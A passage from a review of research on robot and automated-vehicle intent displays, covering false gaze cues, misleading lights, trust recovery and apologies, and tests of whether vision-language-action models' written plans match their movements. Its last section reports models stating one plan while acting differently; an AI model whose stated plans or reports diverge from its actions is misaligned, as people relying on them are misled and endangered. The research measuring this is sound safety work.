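Participants in Moon and colleagues' study reached for the bottle earliest when the robot kept looking at the handover point. But when they compared this with the robot also looking up at their face, 21 of 32 said the added glance made it easier to tell when to take the bottle. That majority is too small to be statistically significant, but there is no sign that people recognised the faster cue as the better one. Eye contact may have felt like permission to take the bottle even though it didn't speed them up.

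The distracted walkers in Goyal and colleagues' hallway showed a similar gap between ratings and behaviour.

Ratings also depend on factors unrelated to the signal. Moon and colleagues' participants tended to say that the second handover communicated timing better, whichever gaze pattern it used. All 32 people in the Baxter experiment enjoyed the headset most, which may partly reflect the novelty of wearing one in 2017. Their usability scores were slightly higher for no display than for the headset (38.9 against 37.9, not a significant difference), perhaps because watching an arm with a stop button in hand is so simple. Yet nobody said they would prefer to do the task without a display.

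A useful signal can also be unpleasant. One person who saw the drone as an eyeball had "a pretty good idea" of its direction but found it unnerving. Some of Pilacinski and colleagues' participants disliked feeling that the Baxter was watching them. In the monitor experiment, people rated a Sawyer with the pixel eyes as looking the least competent, although those eyes produced the quickest eye movements toward the letter when the cue was correct.

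Behaviour is better evidence than reported trust for judging who a false display would mislead. A worker who reports little trust in a robot's eyes may still start reaching half a second earlier because of them.

### Accuracy supplied by the experimenter

Like the scripted experiments discussed earlier, most of these experiments can't show how often a working robot's display is wrong, because the researchers made the display accurate. The PR2 looked at the right spot because its arm always went to the same preset position. The blue arm in the headset showed a plan that the real arm did not carry out while people were judging it, so nobody could compare the two. In *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023), a projector shows a virtual arm moving one second ahead of the real one, so a change of plan within that second could make the preview wrong.

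Hetherington and colleagues still noticed errors in their films. In some, the robot began to turn before the signal updated, and in others, the lights flashed unexpectedly because the planned path kept changing. They suggest that these errors may be typical of less controlled conditions. They did not count the errors, so the films provide no error rate either.

Experiments with accurate displays measure the benefit of a correct signal, which helps in deciding how many errors are tolerable. Suppose a correct gaze cue saves a worker 0.63 seconds, as it did with the PR2, and a false one means repeating the Sawyer's whole 11-second cycle. The display saves time overall only if fewer than about 5.4% of its cues are false (0.63 ÷ 11.63). This is only a rough guide because it combines figures from two different robots and assumes that a false cue never injures anyone. The tolerable rate would be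 far lower if the arm carried a blade.

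## Experiments in which a robot's display is wrong

A break-even rate like 5.4% depends on how much harm a false cue does. Researchers measure this in mismatch trials, in which they deliberately make the display contradict the robot's movement. Like the experiments with accurate displays, these trials can't show how often working displays fail, but they show whether people notice a false cue, how much it slows them down and how long they remember it.

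### Two false cues in 38 movements

The most complete evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch in Berlin, who ran the same study twice, with 42 new participants each time. In each run, the Sawyer robot's screen showed eyes to 14 participants, arrows to another 14 and nothing to the rest. Participants tapped the square they expected the arm to reach, then spent the remaining time on a memory task that involved counting pentagons, heptagons and decagons. Predicting quickly left more time for the memory task, so participants had a reason to use the display.

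The cues were correct for the first 18 movements. On the 19th and 20th, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong square. The cues were correct again for the last 18.

| Average time to pick the correct square | Eyes | Arrows | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| Second study | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |

The eyes helped most in the six movements just before the errors. People who saw the eyes picked the right square sooner than people with no display, by 893 milliseconds in the first study and 722 milliseconds in the second. In the six movements after the errors, the difference was no longer statistically significant in either study. People with no display, who had seen no false cue, kept the same pace throughout.

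The advantage probably shrank but did not disappear. The reported effect sizes imply that the eyes still saved roughly 0.44 seconds in the first study and 0.25 in the second, but groups of 14 are too small to distinguish savings of that size from zero. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch had expected the errors to leave people slower than if they had never had a display. People were more cautious for six movements, which added about 2.7 seconds in total, but even then they did no worse than the group without a display.

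These comparisons exclude the two false movements themselves, so they show how cautious people became afterwards but not how many tapped cyan while the arm was moving to yellow. Someone with a hand beside the yellow square would most want to know that number. Overall accuracy doesn't show it either. In the first study, accuracy was 88% with eyes and 95% in the other two groups, but in the second it was about 95% in all three.

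Predictions sped up again during the last 12 movements. Pooling both studies, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch found that the eyes still helped measurably after the errors, though less than before.

Participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. In the middle block of the first study, people whose robot displayed eyes on its screen looked toward the arm about 20 times per six movements, compared with 31 times for people with no display. In the second study, the figures were 18 and 25. A display therefore draws some attention away from the arm, and people can only discover that a cue is false by watching the arm. After the errors, people in the first study looked at the arm more often. In the second study, this increase was clear only in the group shown eyes.

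The tracker could not follow a moving arm, so these counts include glances at the background behind it. The background was plain and the same for every group, so this shouldn't affect the comparison much.

### How trust fell and came back

Participants rated two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", from 1 to 5. The table gives the averages.

| Display | After 12 correct movements | After the block with two false cues | After 12 more correct movements |
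|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, first study | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| Eyes, second study | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.36 |
| Arrows, first study | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| Arrows, second study | 3.96 | 3.14 | 3.93 |
| None, first study | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| None, second study | 3.64 | 3.79 | 3.64 |

The false cues came in the middle of their block. Six correct movements followed before participants filled in the questionnaire, but their trust was still reduced.

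Trust in the eyes fell by about a third of the scale's range, much more than an estimate based on counting correct and false cues would have fallen. Suppose someone estimates the display's reliability this way, starting with one imaginary case of each and including six demonstration movements that participants watched beforehand. The estimate would be 95% at the first of these ratings, 91% at the second and 93% at the third. Trust isn't a probability, so the two can't be compared directly, but people seem to have reacted to more than the count. That may be reasonable, because two errors in a row look like a fault that has just developed, and a person who suspects a fault should pay more attention to the latest movements than to the first 18.

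Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch describe trust as fully restored by the end of the second study, because the final ratings did not differ significantly from those before the errors. With 14 people per group, that conclusion is too strong for the group shown eyes. Its average final rating was still 0.36 points lower than before the errors in the first study and 0.46 points lower in the second, so the group had regained about three quarters of the lost trust in the first study and two thirds in the second. The group shown arrows regained nearly all of its lost trust in the second study.

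Trust also fell further with eyes than with arrows. In the first study, five of the 14 people shown eyes said they had always used them to predict the robot's movement, compared with one of the 14 shown arrows. This heavier reliance on the eyes may explain the larger drop in trust, but the researchers did not test this.

In both studies, people slowed down and lost trust. But trust does not reliably predict behavior. A review that Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch cite found an average correlation of only 0.11 between trust and how much people depend on a system, so someone who gives the robot a low trust rating may still follow its next cue.

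### When few people noticed

The earlier Berlin experiment used the same robot, squares and number of false cues, but its results were very different. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch reported in 2025 that only nine of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed that any cue was wrong. Trust rose in all three groups, including the one with no display, and did not fall after the errors.

Trust had fallen during the first block even though every cue was correct, possibly because of how the arm moved. Its joints made it swing along a curve instead of heading straight for the square, and 11 of the 42 participants described this as faulty. One suggested that the robot was "faking" a movement toward other squares, and others thought it had changed its mind at the last moment. More people reported this nonexistent fault than noticed the real one. Trust probably recovered because participants got used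 to the curved path, not because of the display.

For the 2026 studies, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch made four changes:

- They told participants that the eyes or arrows showed the robot's next target. In 2025 they had left people to work this out.
- They added the demonstration, in which the arm visited each square in turn with the matching cue.
- They kept the cue fixed on the target throughout the reach, instead of letting it briefly follow the arm.
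- They exaggerated the difference between near and far squares, so that people could tell the rows apart.

After these changes, 25 of 28 people noticed the false cues in the first study and 22 of 28 in the second. The number who said they never used the cues fell from 10 of 28 to four and then to two. The researchers made all the changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The instructions probably mattered a lot, because in 2025 most people had used the cues only sometimes or never.

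Besides improving speed, the exaggerated directions may have made mistakes in the display easier to catch, because the cue was less exact but easier to read. A person who isn't sure which row the eyes are pointing to can't tell a false cue from a true one they have misread, and may well assume they misread it.

Each participant saw two false cues. If they had the same independent chance of spotting each one, that chance would be about 18% in the 2025 experiment and 60% in the 2026 experiment. The second false cue came straight after the first and was probably easier to spot, so people might miss a single false cue even more often than these figures suggest. Participants only had to watch for the arm's target and count shapes, yet nine of the 56 who had been told what the cues meant missed both false ones.

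A factory that relied on workers to report false cues would therefore miss many of them. Stable trust ratings would not show that the display was accurate either, because the 2025 ratings rose while the display was making mistakes.

### Whether people can ignore robot eyes

People seem to follow a gaze without deciding to, so a false gaze cue would be hard to resist. Onnasch, Kostadinova and Schweidler tested this online with 184 people in *Humans Can't Resist Robot Eyes* (2022). As in the previous section's monitor test of eye designs, human eyes, robot eyes or arrows pointed to one of eight positions before people identified a letter with a key press. In 32 of 160 trials, the letter appeared somewhere else.

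People took 620 milliseconds to respond after a correct cue and 824 milliseconds after a wrong one. In the extra 204 milliseconds, an arm moving at 50 cm per second would travel about 10 cm, the width of one of the Berlin squares. People responded fastest to robot eyes when the cue was correct. When it was wrong, they were slowest with arrows and fastest with photographed human eyes, perhaps because the photographs were smaller and had less contrast.

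Onnasch and colleagues conclude that robot eyes shift people's attention reflexively. Their experiment shows convincingly that people are slower when the eyes are wrong, but this may not be a reflex. The eyes were right 80% of the time, and with eight possible positions, people had good reason to follow them deliberately. Wrong arrows also slowed people down, although the researchers had predicted that arrows would not shift attention reflexively. A stricter test would use cues that carry no information, so people would gain nothing by following them. Gregory and Jackson ran an experiment of this kind, which Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch discuss, and found that arrows worked about as well as a pictured face, and sometimes better.

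Friebe, Malinovská and colleagues (2022), in *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction*, also found that people responded more slowly when a robot in the room with them looked toward the wrong target.

The Berlin participants who ignored the eyes in 2025 were less likely to see them than participants in the online test were to see the cue. In the online test, the cue appeared exactly where participants were already looking. The Berlin participants had to attend to a tablet, a moving arm and a memory task, and looked at the screen with eyes only about one and a half times per movement. A glance may shift attention automatically, but only if people see it. A false gaze cue is therefore most dangerous to people who habitually check the robot's face.

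People may read a robot's eyes as a sign of where its arm will move even when the two are unconnected. At the end of the online experiment, participants saw a picture of a Sawyer robot with the eyes or arrows from their own trials on its screen, and rated how helpful these would be for telling where the arm was about to move. Robot eyes scored highest and arrows lowest. Participants had not seen an arm move during the experiment, so they had no evidence that the eyes were connected to one. Some workers will probably read a face as a signal even if the manufacturer added it only to make the arm look friendly.

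Friendliness itself may have little value in a factory. *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention* (Onnasch and Hildebrandt, 2022) examined humanlike design on an industrial robot, and Onnasch and colleagues list it among studies in which such a design lowered trust and made the robot seem less reliable. Decorative eyes can therefore do harm even if they never point to a wrong square. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch recommend humanlike features only where they serve the task.

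### Signals that contradict each other

In the Berlin studies, the false cue contradicted what the arm did. A robot can also give two conflicting signals, so a person has to decide which one to believe.

Lúčny and colleagues had the small humanoid robot NICO give conflicting cues in two of the seven parts of each session. Its arm reached toward one point on the touchscreen while its head turned toward a spot slightly to one side. Each of the 28 students saw 70 such movements. The paper gives results only for the other five parts, in which the robot used its head alone, its arm alone or both in agreement.

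The results for the separate signals allow a rough prediction of how far a false gaze cue would mislead people. A standard way to combine two uncertain measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its squared error. The arm's average error, given earlier, was 121 mm at 60% of the distance and 85 mm at 80%, and the error for the head alone was about 100 mm. With these errors, a head turned toward a spot 10 cm from the true target would pull people's guesses about 6 cm toward that spot at 60% and about 4 cm at 80%. The real figures could differ because some of the students' errors were systematic, which the rule ignores. The prediction suggests that a false gaze cue loses influence only gradually as the arm approaches its target.

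Salem, Eyssel and colleagues (2013), in *To Err is Human(-like)*, measured how contradictory signals affect a simple household task. A Honda humanoid told 62 people, one at a time, where to put nine kitchen items. For one group it only spoke. For another it added 21 matching gestures, such as pointing up while saying "put it up there". For the third, 11 of the 21 gestures did not match the words, so the robot might say "up" and point down. The spoken instructions were correct and complete for all three groups, so anyone who ignored the gestures could do the task perfectly.

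| | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items not placed correctly | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Liking for the robot (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Own competence (1 to 5) | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |

Correct gestures barely changed the number of mistakes, but false ones quadrupled it. A redundant display can therefore increase mistakes when it fails, without any measurable benefit when it works. Designers of a cobot that already announces its target aloud might consider this before adding a pointing hand.

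Participants were told not to guess and could also put an item on a side table if they hadn't understood, but few did. Most of the errors in the mismatched group were items in the wrong place, so contradictory signals usually led people to act on a wrong belief instead of stopping.

Yet this group liked the robot best. The difference was significant only compared with the robot that did not gesture, so the study doesn't establish that people prefer false gestures to true ones. It does show that people can like a robot that makes them perform worse. Several participants told the experimenter afterwards that the robot was "cheeky" or had been trying to fool them. Salem and colleagues suggest that unpredictable behaviour made it seem more alive.

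This appears to contradict the Berlin result, in which false cues considerably reduced trust in the robot, but the two studies measured different things. Salem and colleagues measured liking by whether the robot seemed polite, sympathetic and humble, whereas the Berlin participants said whether they could rely on it. A person can like a robot without relying on it. Salem's participants also spent about five minutes with the robot, and its worst mistake put an eggcup in the wrong drawer. They might have liked it less after working with it for a full shift.

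The ratings of competence are more worrying. People in the mismatched group rated their own performance lower, which was partly fair because they had made more mistakes, but the robot's gestures had caused those mistakes. A worker who blames a mistake on their own inattention has no reason to report the display.

### Robots that admit a mistake

The robot did not say that it had been wrong in any of these experiments. Giving correct cues again was enough to restore most of the lost trust in the Berlin arm. A study of other kinds of failure suggests that acknowledging the error might restore trust faster.

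Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six picture puzzles together with TIAGo, a one-armed robot from PAL Robotics. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as though it were holding the piece. Each person experienced three kinds of response, one after each failure:

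- The robot said nothing and continued.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any repairs.
- It named the mistake and apologised. If it had misplaced or dropped a piece, it also put this right.

Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after a first puzzle without errors and 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it gave either a vague apology or a full explanation with a repair than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between those two responses, even though the vague apology left the repair to the person, so most of the gain seems to have come from acknowledging the mistake.

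Silence left people unsure what to do. After the robot put a piece in the wrong place, one participant began to think "I was analysing the puzzle wrong". As in the Honda kitchen, the person blamed themselves for the robot's error.

Acknowledging the freeze did not help. Many participants had thought it was normal processing time. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that calling it a failure may have drawn attention to something people would otherwise have tolerated.

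None of these failures was a false intent display, although the gripper that travelled empty came close, because its movement implied that it held a piece. If the results also apply to false displays, a cobot could keep more of its users' trust by saying "my last signal was wrong". It would need software that compares the displayed target with where the arm ended up. The software would not need to identify why they differed, since the vague apology worked nearly as well.

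Most people in the 2025 Berlin experiment never noticed the false cues, so a robot that announced them would probably have lost trust, as the result for freezing hints. A manufacturer that wanted high ratings would therefore have a reason to acknowledge only the errors people had already seen. But announcing the unnoticed errors is more important for safety, because they leave people relying on a faulty display.

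Restoring trust can also be harmful. If a display keeps failing at the same rate, an apology that persuades people to rely on it again exposes them to the next false cue. A better acknowledgement would include how often the display has been wrong, so people could decide how closely to watch the arm.

### Errors on the experimenter's terms

The experimenters chose how often the displays failed and what a failure could cost.

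| Experiment | Signals that were wrong | Worst result for a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 2025 and 2026 (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch) | 2 of 38 | Less time for a memory task |
| Letters on a screen (Onnasch and colleagues) | 32 of 160 | A slower key press |
| Kitchen instructions (Salem and colleagues) | 11 of 21 gestures | A misplaced item |

Even the lowest of these rates, two false cues in 38 movements, is high for a machine at work. An arm moving at the Sawyer's pace would give nearly 140 false cues in an eight-hour shift, and workers would soon stop looking at the screen. A display that was wrong once in a thousand movements would be more dangerous, because its users would have seen hundreds of correct cues before the first false one. The Berlin participants had seen 24, counting the demonstration. By the tally described earlier, one error after a thousand correct cues would lower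 the estimated reliability only from 99.9% to 99.8%. Nobody in these experiments had nearly that much experience with a correct display, so the results may understate how firmly a long-serving worker would believe it.

Participants were also unlike the people who work beside cobots. Students made up 27 of the 42 participants in the first of the 2026 Berlin studies and about four fifths in the second. This probably matters little for how quickly people follow a cue with their eyes, a basic ability that most people share. It matters more for trust, which depends on experience with robots, and for error detection, since a machine operator might know the arm's usual movements well enough to spot a false cue at once.

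The largest difference is that the robot could not hit anyone. The Berlin participants sat out of the arm's way, with their heads on a chin rest, and tapped a tablet. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch argue that sitting close to a moving industrial robot still made people feel somewhat vulnerable, and the fall in trust suggests that they took the errors seriously. But a person who could be injured might check the arm before every reach, and the experiments would then exaggerate the danger of a false cue. A person hurrying to meet a quota might instead check it less than the students did.

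For ethical reasons, Tabatabaei and colleagues had to choose failures that could not hurt anyone or damage anything, and any laboratory would face the same limit. Virtual reality partly avoids this limit because a simulated arm can strike a simulated hand. Researchers could then count how many people reach into the arm's path during the movement that the display gets wrong, a figure missing from the Berlin results.

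## Experiments in which a vehicle's display contradicts its motion

Researchers have counted how many people step into the path of an automated car because of a false display. Like a cobot's coworker, a pedestrian facing such a car has to guess a machine's next move without a driver to look to for help. Developers have therefore proposed lights, symbols and text on the outside of the car to show whether it will yield, known as external human–machine interfaces (eHMIs). In a simulator, people can safely walk in front of a virtual car when its display is wrong, a test that the cobot experiments did not include.

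### One wrong symbol in twelve crossings

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked along a pavement until a waste container blocked the way. A banknote in the middle of the road gave them another reason to step off the pavement. Each time, a car approached at 30 km/h from 39 m away. A green walking figure on its front meant it would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would drive on.

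Nine of the 18 participants saw a wrong symbol on the ninth of their 12 crossings. For about half of them, the car displayed the green figure but kept going, and for the rest it displayed the hand but stopped. All nine stayed off the road. In the other 207 crossings, everyone did what the symbol indicated. This fits a cautious rule of crossing only when the display and the car's motion both suggest that it is safe. A person following that rule would not be hurt by a false "go", though a false "wait" would delay them a little.

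However, only four or five people saw the false "go". Even if none of five people step out, the true rate of stepping out could be as high as 45% (95% confidence). Ratings of safety, trust and confidence dropped sharply after the mismatch and recovered on the next crossing. Only two of the nine later said that the car had not behaved as expected, and nobody told the experimenter that the display had been wrong.

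### A third of pedestrians on the road

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, ran a larger test in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Sixty participants wore 3D glasses and could walk freely through a street projected in a room 9 m long and 4 m wide. Each faced an approaching car 50 times on a single-lane road. The car came around a corner at 48 km/h and either drove past or stopped 3 m short of them. In three quarters of the trials in which it yielded, a bright band of white light pulsed around it. The consent form said that the light meant the car was yielding, and that without the light it might or might not yield.

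The light was correct the first 18 times it came on. In trial 37, it came on when the car was 38 m away, but the car did not slow down. The same thing happened in trial 50.

The analysis covers 53 people, because the researchers excluded seven who had repeatedly walked out in front of cars that were not yielding. In the first failure trial, 19 people (36%) were on the road when the car passed. In the second, five were (9%). Before the first failure, each person had completed 12 trials in which the car neither yielded nor lit up, and people had been on the road in only four of those 636 trials. The exclusions lower that baseline, but the false light clearly led people to step into the road.

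The car arrived 2.8 seconds after the light came on. Someone who took a second to react and then walked at 1.4 metres per second would have been about 2.6 metres into the 4.2-metre lane by then, directly in front of the car. Some participants noticed that the car wasn't braking and stepped back. Others had walked more than a metre into the road, and the virtual car hit them. The paper does not report how many were hit.

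Average trust fell to between 1.6 and 2.4 on a ten-point scale in the failure trials. It rebounded as soon as the light worked again, but not quite to its earlier level. The remaining loss was clear in one of the study's two groups and borderline in the other. Both groups also stepped out later than before. Most trust also returned quickly after false cobot cues, but here people's caution measurably affected their safety as well.

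In normal trials, one group saw the light come on a second before the car began to brake, and the other saw it a second after. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to make people more careless, but in the first failure trial it made no difference (10 of 28 people on the road, against 9 of 25). In the second, nobody in the early group was on the road, compared with five in the late group. The researchers suggest that people who got the light early had time to wait and check that the car was slowing, while those who got it late had little time to do so. They caution that this result needs replication.

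A false display can also make people feel safer. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) tested automated vehicles with 149 people online. Each vehicle had a band of LEDs around its body, which was off, steadily lit or showing a moving pattern that signalled yielding. The moving pattern raised perceived safety both when the vehicle yielded and when it didn't. Because these were online ratings, they can't show who would have stepped out.

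### Accurate displays that mislead

An accurate display can still lead someone to step in front of a car, for example if the car is slowing for traffic ahead and a pedestrian assumes it is stopping for them. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested this with 29 people in virtual reality. In 24 of every 30 trials the approaching car yielded to the participant, and in the other six it was slowing for a red light further on. The car flashed its headlights, pulsed a cyan light band or gave no signal. Nobody explained the signals to participants, but drivers in Britain commonly flash their headlights to give way.

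When the car was slowing for the traffic light, it hit participants 14 times, 11 of them after flashing its headlights. Collisions occurred in about 6% of these trials with flashing headlights and 1% of those without. The exact rates are uncertain because only five people were involved. Most of the headlight collisions came in the first two such trials, and people grew more cautious with experience. The unfamiliar light band produced few collisions, probably because people did not yet take it as an invitation to cross.

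The display on one vehicle can also distort people's judgment of another. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people wearing eye trackers crossed two lanes of slow virtual traffic. Cars yielded in one lane but not in the other. Some cars had signs addressed to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), and others had signs describing the car ("Braking" or "Driving"). Every sign was correct for the car that carried it.

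In the worst case, a car in the far lane yielded while cars in the near lane, which had no signs, did not. When the far car's sign read "Walk", the researchers classified 24 of the 45 people (53%) as misled, compared with five (11%) when it read "Braking". Even when the near cars carried "Stop" signs, a far-lane "Walk" sign misled 21 people (47%).

"Misled" here means that someone looked at the near lane and waited less time than normal without the far-lane sign. It doesn't mean that a car hit them. The measure may overstate the harm, since a good display is supposed to shorten the wait, but safety margins also shrank. Without signs, people left the near lane an average of 2.6 seconds before the next car arrived. The margin was 1.7 to 2.0 seconds with signs on the cars in one lane, and 1.2 to 1.9 seconds with signs in both lanes. Participants still rated the "Walk" and "Stop" signs as more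 useful than the others.

For cobots, this is a reason to show what the arm will do instead of telling people what they may do. A green light that means "you may reach in" could be correct for one arm but dangerous if a second arm shares the table. Equipping only some machines with displays may also cause problems. In *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk warning eHMI penetration rates* (2026), when only some vehicles had warning displays, people crossed less often in front of those vehicles, had a higher mental workload and were less aware of the situation.

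Projected paths can also be hard to read when they change. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) describes vehicles that projected their intended paths on the ground. Trust was higher with the projections than without them, but when several vehicles were present, trust dropped when one began to turn or yield. Nine participants had trouble reading the changed projection quickly enough. A cobot's projected path would also change whenever the arm replanned, so people may need time to understand even a correct update.

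### Do people mainly watch the car?

One objection is that a wrong display should do little harm, because pedestrians base their decisions mostly on how a car moves. There is good evidence for the premise. In *Investigating the Influence of External Car Displays on Pedestrians’ Crossing Behavior* (Holländer, Colley and colleagues, 2019), 32 people made the correct decision in 98% of cases, apparently relying mainly on the car's motion. The displays mostly made them decide faster. *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* also supports the objection, because people crossed in front of a moving car about twice as often when it was yielding to them as when it was slowing for the traffic light. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Dey and colleagues in which the car's movement sometimes contradicted its light. People's willingness to cross then depended mainly on the movement.

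The Leeds result is compatible with all of this. Nearly two thirds of the participants were not on the road when the light failed, so most people probably relied on the car's motion, or at least checked it in time. The danger is to those who were on the road. In the 32-person experiment, the displays always agreed with the car, so the high accuracy in that experiment can't show what people would have done if the two had conflicted.

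The benefit of a display also depends on people acting before the vehicle's motion is clear. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research showing that displays shorten a crossing by about a second, and notes that this may not justify their cost. Pedestrians would otherwise have spent much of that second checking that the car was slowing. Those who always check the motion first therefore save little time, but checking protects them if the display is false.

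### Robotaxis on real streets

Robotaxis could provide evidence from real streets. Waymo (2023) described using the dome on top of its cars to communicate with other road users as well as passengers. According to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*, the company planned to start with two messages on the dome's LEDs.

These sources don't report how often the messages matched what the cars did. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* recounts a journalist's test in which more than a dozen Waymo cars failed to stop for him at a crossing in one week. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. He counted failures to yield, not false displays, so his test doesn't show how often the displays were false.

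Evidence from ordinary traffic suggests that people adjust to unreliable signals. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of drivers in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable, with drivers in Britain. The Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how other cars moved, while the British drivers relied heavily on the indicators.

### From cars to cobots

The Leeds car and the Berlin Sawyer arm each gave the same number of correct signals before their first false one, which makes the two experiments easier to compare.

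| | Car in Leeds | Sawyer arm in Berlin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signals before the first false one | 18, plus one in practice | 18, plus six in a demonstration |
| Did participants know what the signal meant? | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | 13.4 m/s | About 0.1 m/s |
| Time from false signal to arrival | 2.8 s | 7 s |
| What participants did in response | Walked onto the road | Tapped a tablet |

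The Sawyer's slow speed gives people more time to notice a mistake, and people can withdraw a hand faster than they can move their whole body. But a faster arm removes the extra time. At 50 cm per second, a 60 cm reach takes 1.2 seconds. If the cue comes one second before the arm moves, the arm arrives 2.2 seconds after the cue, which is less time than the pedestrians had.

An arm's motion is probably easier to check than a car's. The Leeds participants had to notice that an oncoming car was not slowing down, and people judge deceleration poorly. An arm heading for the wrong square moves visibly to one side. But the pedestrians only had to watch the car, while a cobot's coworker is busy with another task and, as the Berlin eye tracking suggests, looks at the arm less when it has a display.

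Cobot workers are probably more likely than pedestrians to follow a false cue, because they see far more correct cues and their employers normally explain what the cues mean. Training could reduce the risk if it also covered how the display can fail, which the Leeds briefing did not. For instance, Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching pedestrians that a car's light may be meant for someone else.

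The effect of the stakes is harder to judge. People are probably more careful around a car that could kill them than around an arm that limits its force, so more than a third might follow a false cue from a cobot. But the Leeds participants knew the car was virtual, and the seven who kept walking in front of it evidently weren't afraid of it, so the share could also be lower.

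## Tests of robots that state their plan in words

In the Berlin and Leeds experiments, the researchers chose which signals would be false. A robot that writes out its plan before moving makes its own errors, so researchers can record the text and the movement and count how often they don't match. So far they have done this mainly with simulated arms and with software that plans paths for cars. Neither is a working cobot, but the counts come closer to the natural rate of mismatches than any staged trial can.

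### How a written plan becomes a movement

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs), the networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, write a short text first. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, trained a model of this kind to control a simulated arm. If someone tells it to put the soup and the butter in a basket, it works in a loop:

1. The model produces a marker that means "think". It then writes the whole plan, the steps it has finished and the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
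2. It produces a marker that means "act". Another part of the network, the action head, takes the camera images, the instruction and the text, and computes a short run of arm movements.
3. The model keeps acting on new images until it produces the "think" marker again.

The action head takes other inputs besides the text, and those are often enough to choose a movement. If the instruction mentions soup and there is one can of soup on the table, the action head can learn to reach for it without using the text. Training doesn't prevent this, because it scores the model on how well it reproduces the annotated text and arm movements in recorded demonstrations, not on whether the arm does what the model has just written. It is also doubtful whether ordinary language models follow their reasoning traces, but with a robot, researchers can compare the text with a physical movement.

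### Correct plans and failed movements

Wu and colleagues tested their model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On ten tasks that the model had trained on, its written plans were 100% correct, but the arm completed only 92% of the trials. Some of the failures were clumsy grasps. In others the arm pursued a different goal, so a bystander who had read the plan would have expected it to go somewhere else. In one case, the model wrote that it would pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

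Wu and colleagues reduced these failures without retraining the model:

1. For each written step, the model generates ten candidate movement sequences. They differ because the action head starts from random noise.
2. Each candidate runs in its own copy of the simulator until the model is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can interpret images, compares the resulting scene with the written step and judges whether the arm has achieved it.
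4. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

| Simulated tasks | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| 13 new combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |
| Familiar tasks with a new background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

These figures are for a model trained on the largest of three sets of demonstrations. With the smallest set, the check didn't help on new combinations (18% without it, 16% with it). The check can only choose among the model's candidates, and a poorly trained model may not produce a good one.

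The check also lets the text influence the movement even if the action head doesn't use it. If someone changed "soup" to "butter" in the written step, GPT-4o would reject every candidate that ended with soup in the gripper. In this sense, a filter can add some causal faithfulness to a model that lacks it.

A cobot would have trouble with the second step. In these tests, the simulator tried out the candidates in a copy of the world in which the arm then moved, so its predictions were about as accurate as possible. A real robot would need a model of its surroundings, including the people. GPT-4o also took 7 to 10 seconds to answer each query, longer than the Berlin Sawyer took to complete its reach, although running the queries in the background hid much of the delay. And because GPT-4o received images only from before and after the movement, it would have approved a candidate that hit someone's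 hand on the way to the soup.

For a different simulated arm, the text was a much worse guide to what the robot did. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes a new text before every ten steps of movement. About 81% of its texts mentioned an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper then moved in the stated direction 9.0% of the time, in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and no more than 2 mm in the other 76.1% of cases.

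The share of false texts may be lower than 91%, because the researchers found the intentions by searching for keywords, and ten steps may be too few for the arm to reach the object it is about to grasp. Movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain this way. After a text that mentioned releasing, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time. Some of those texts may have referred to a later release, but a worker reading them would still have had a poor idea of what the gripper was about to do.

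### Five links from scene to path

The most detailed count comes from driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a planner that describes the scene, justifies a course of action, selects a manoeuvre from a fixed list (such as "yield" combined with "lane keeping"), and then gives 24 points that trace the car's path over the next six seconds. They checked five links in this chain:

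1. The scene description matches the camera image.
2. The justification follows from the scene.
3. The manoeuvre follows from the justification.
4. The path carries out the manoeuvre.
5. The path also does what the justification describes.

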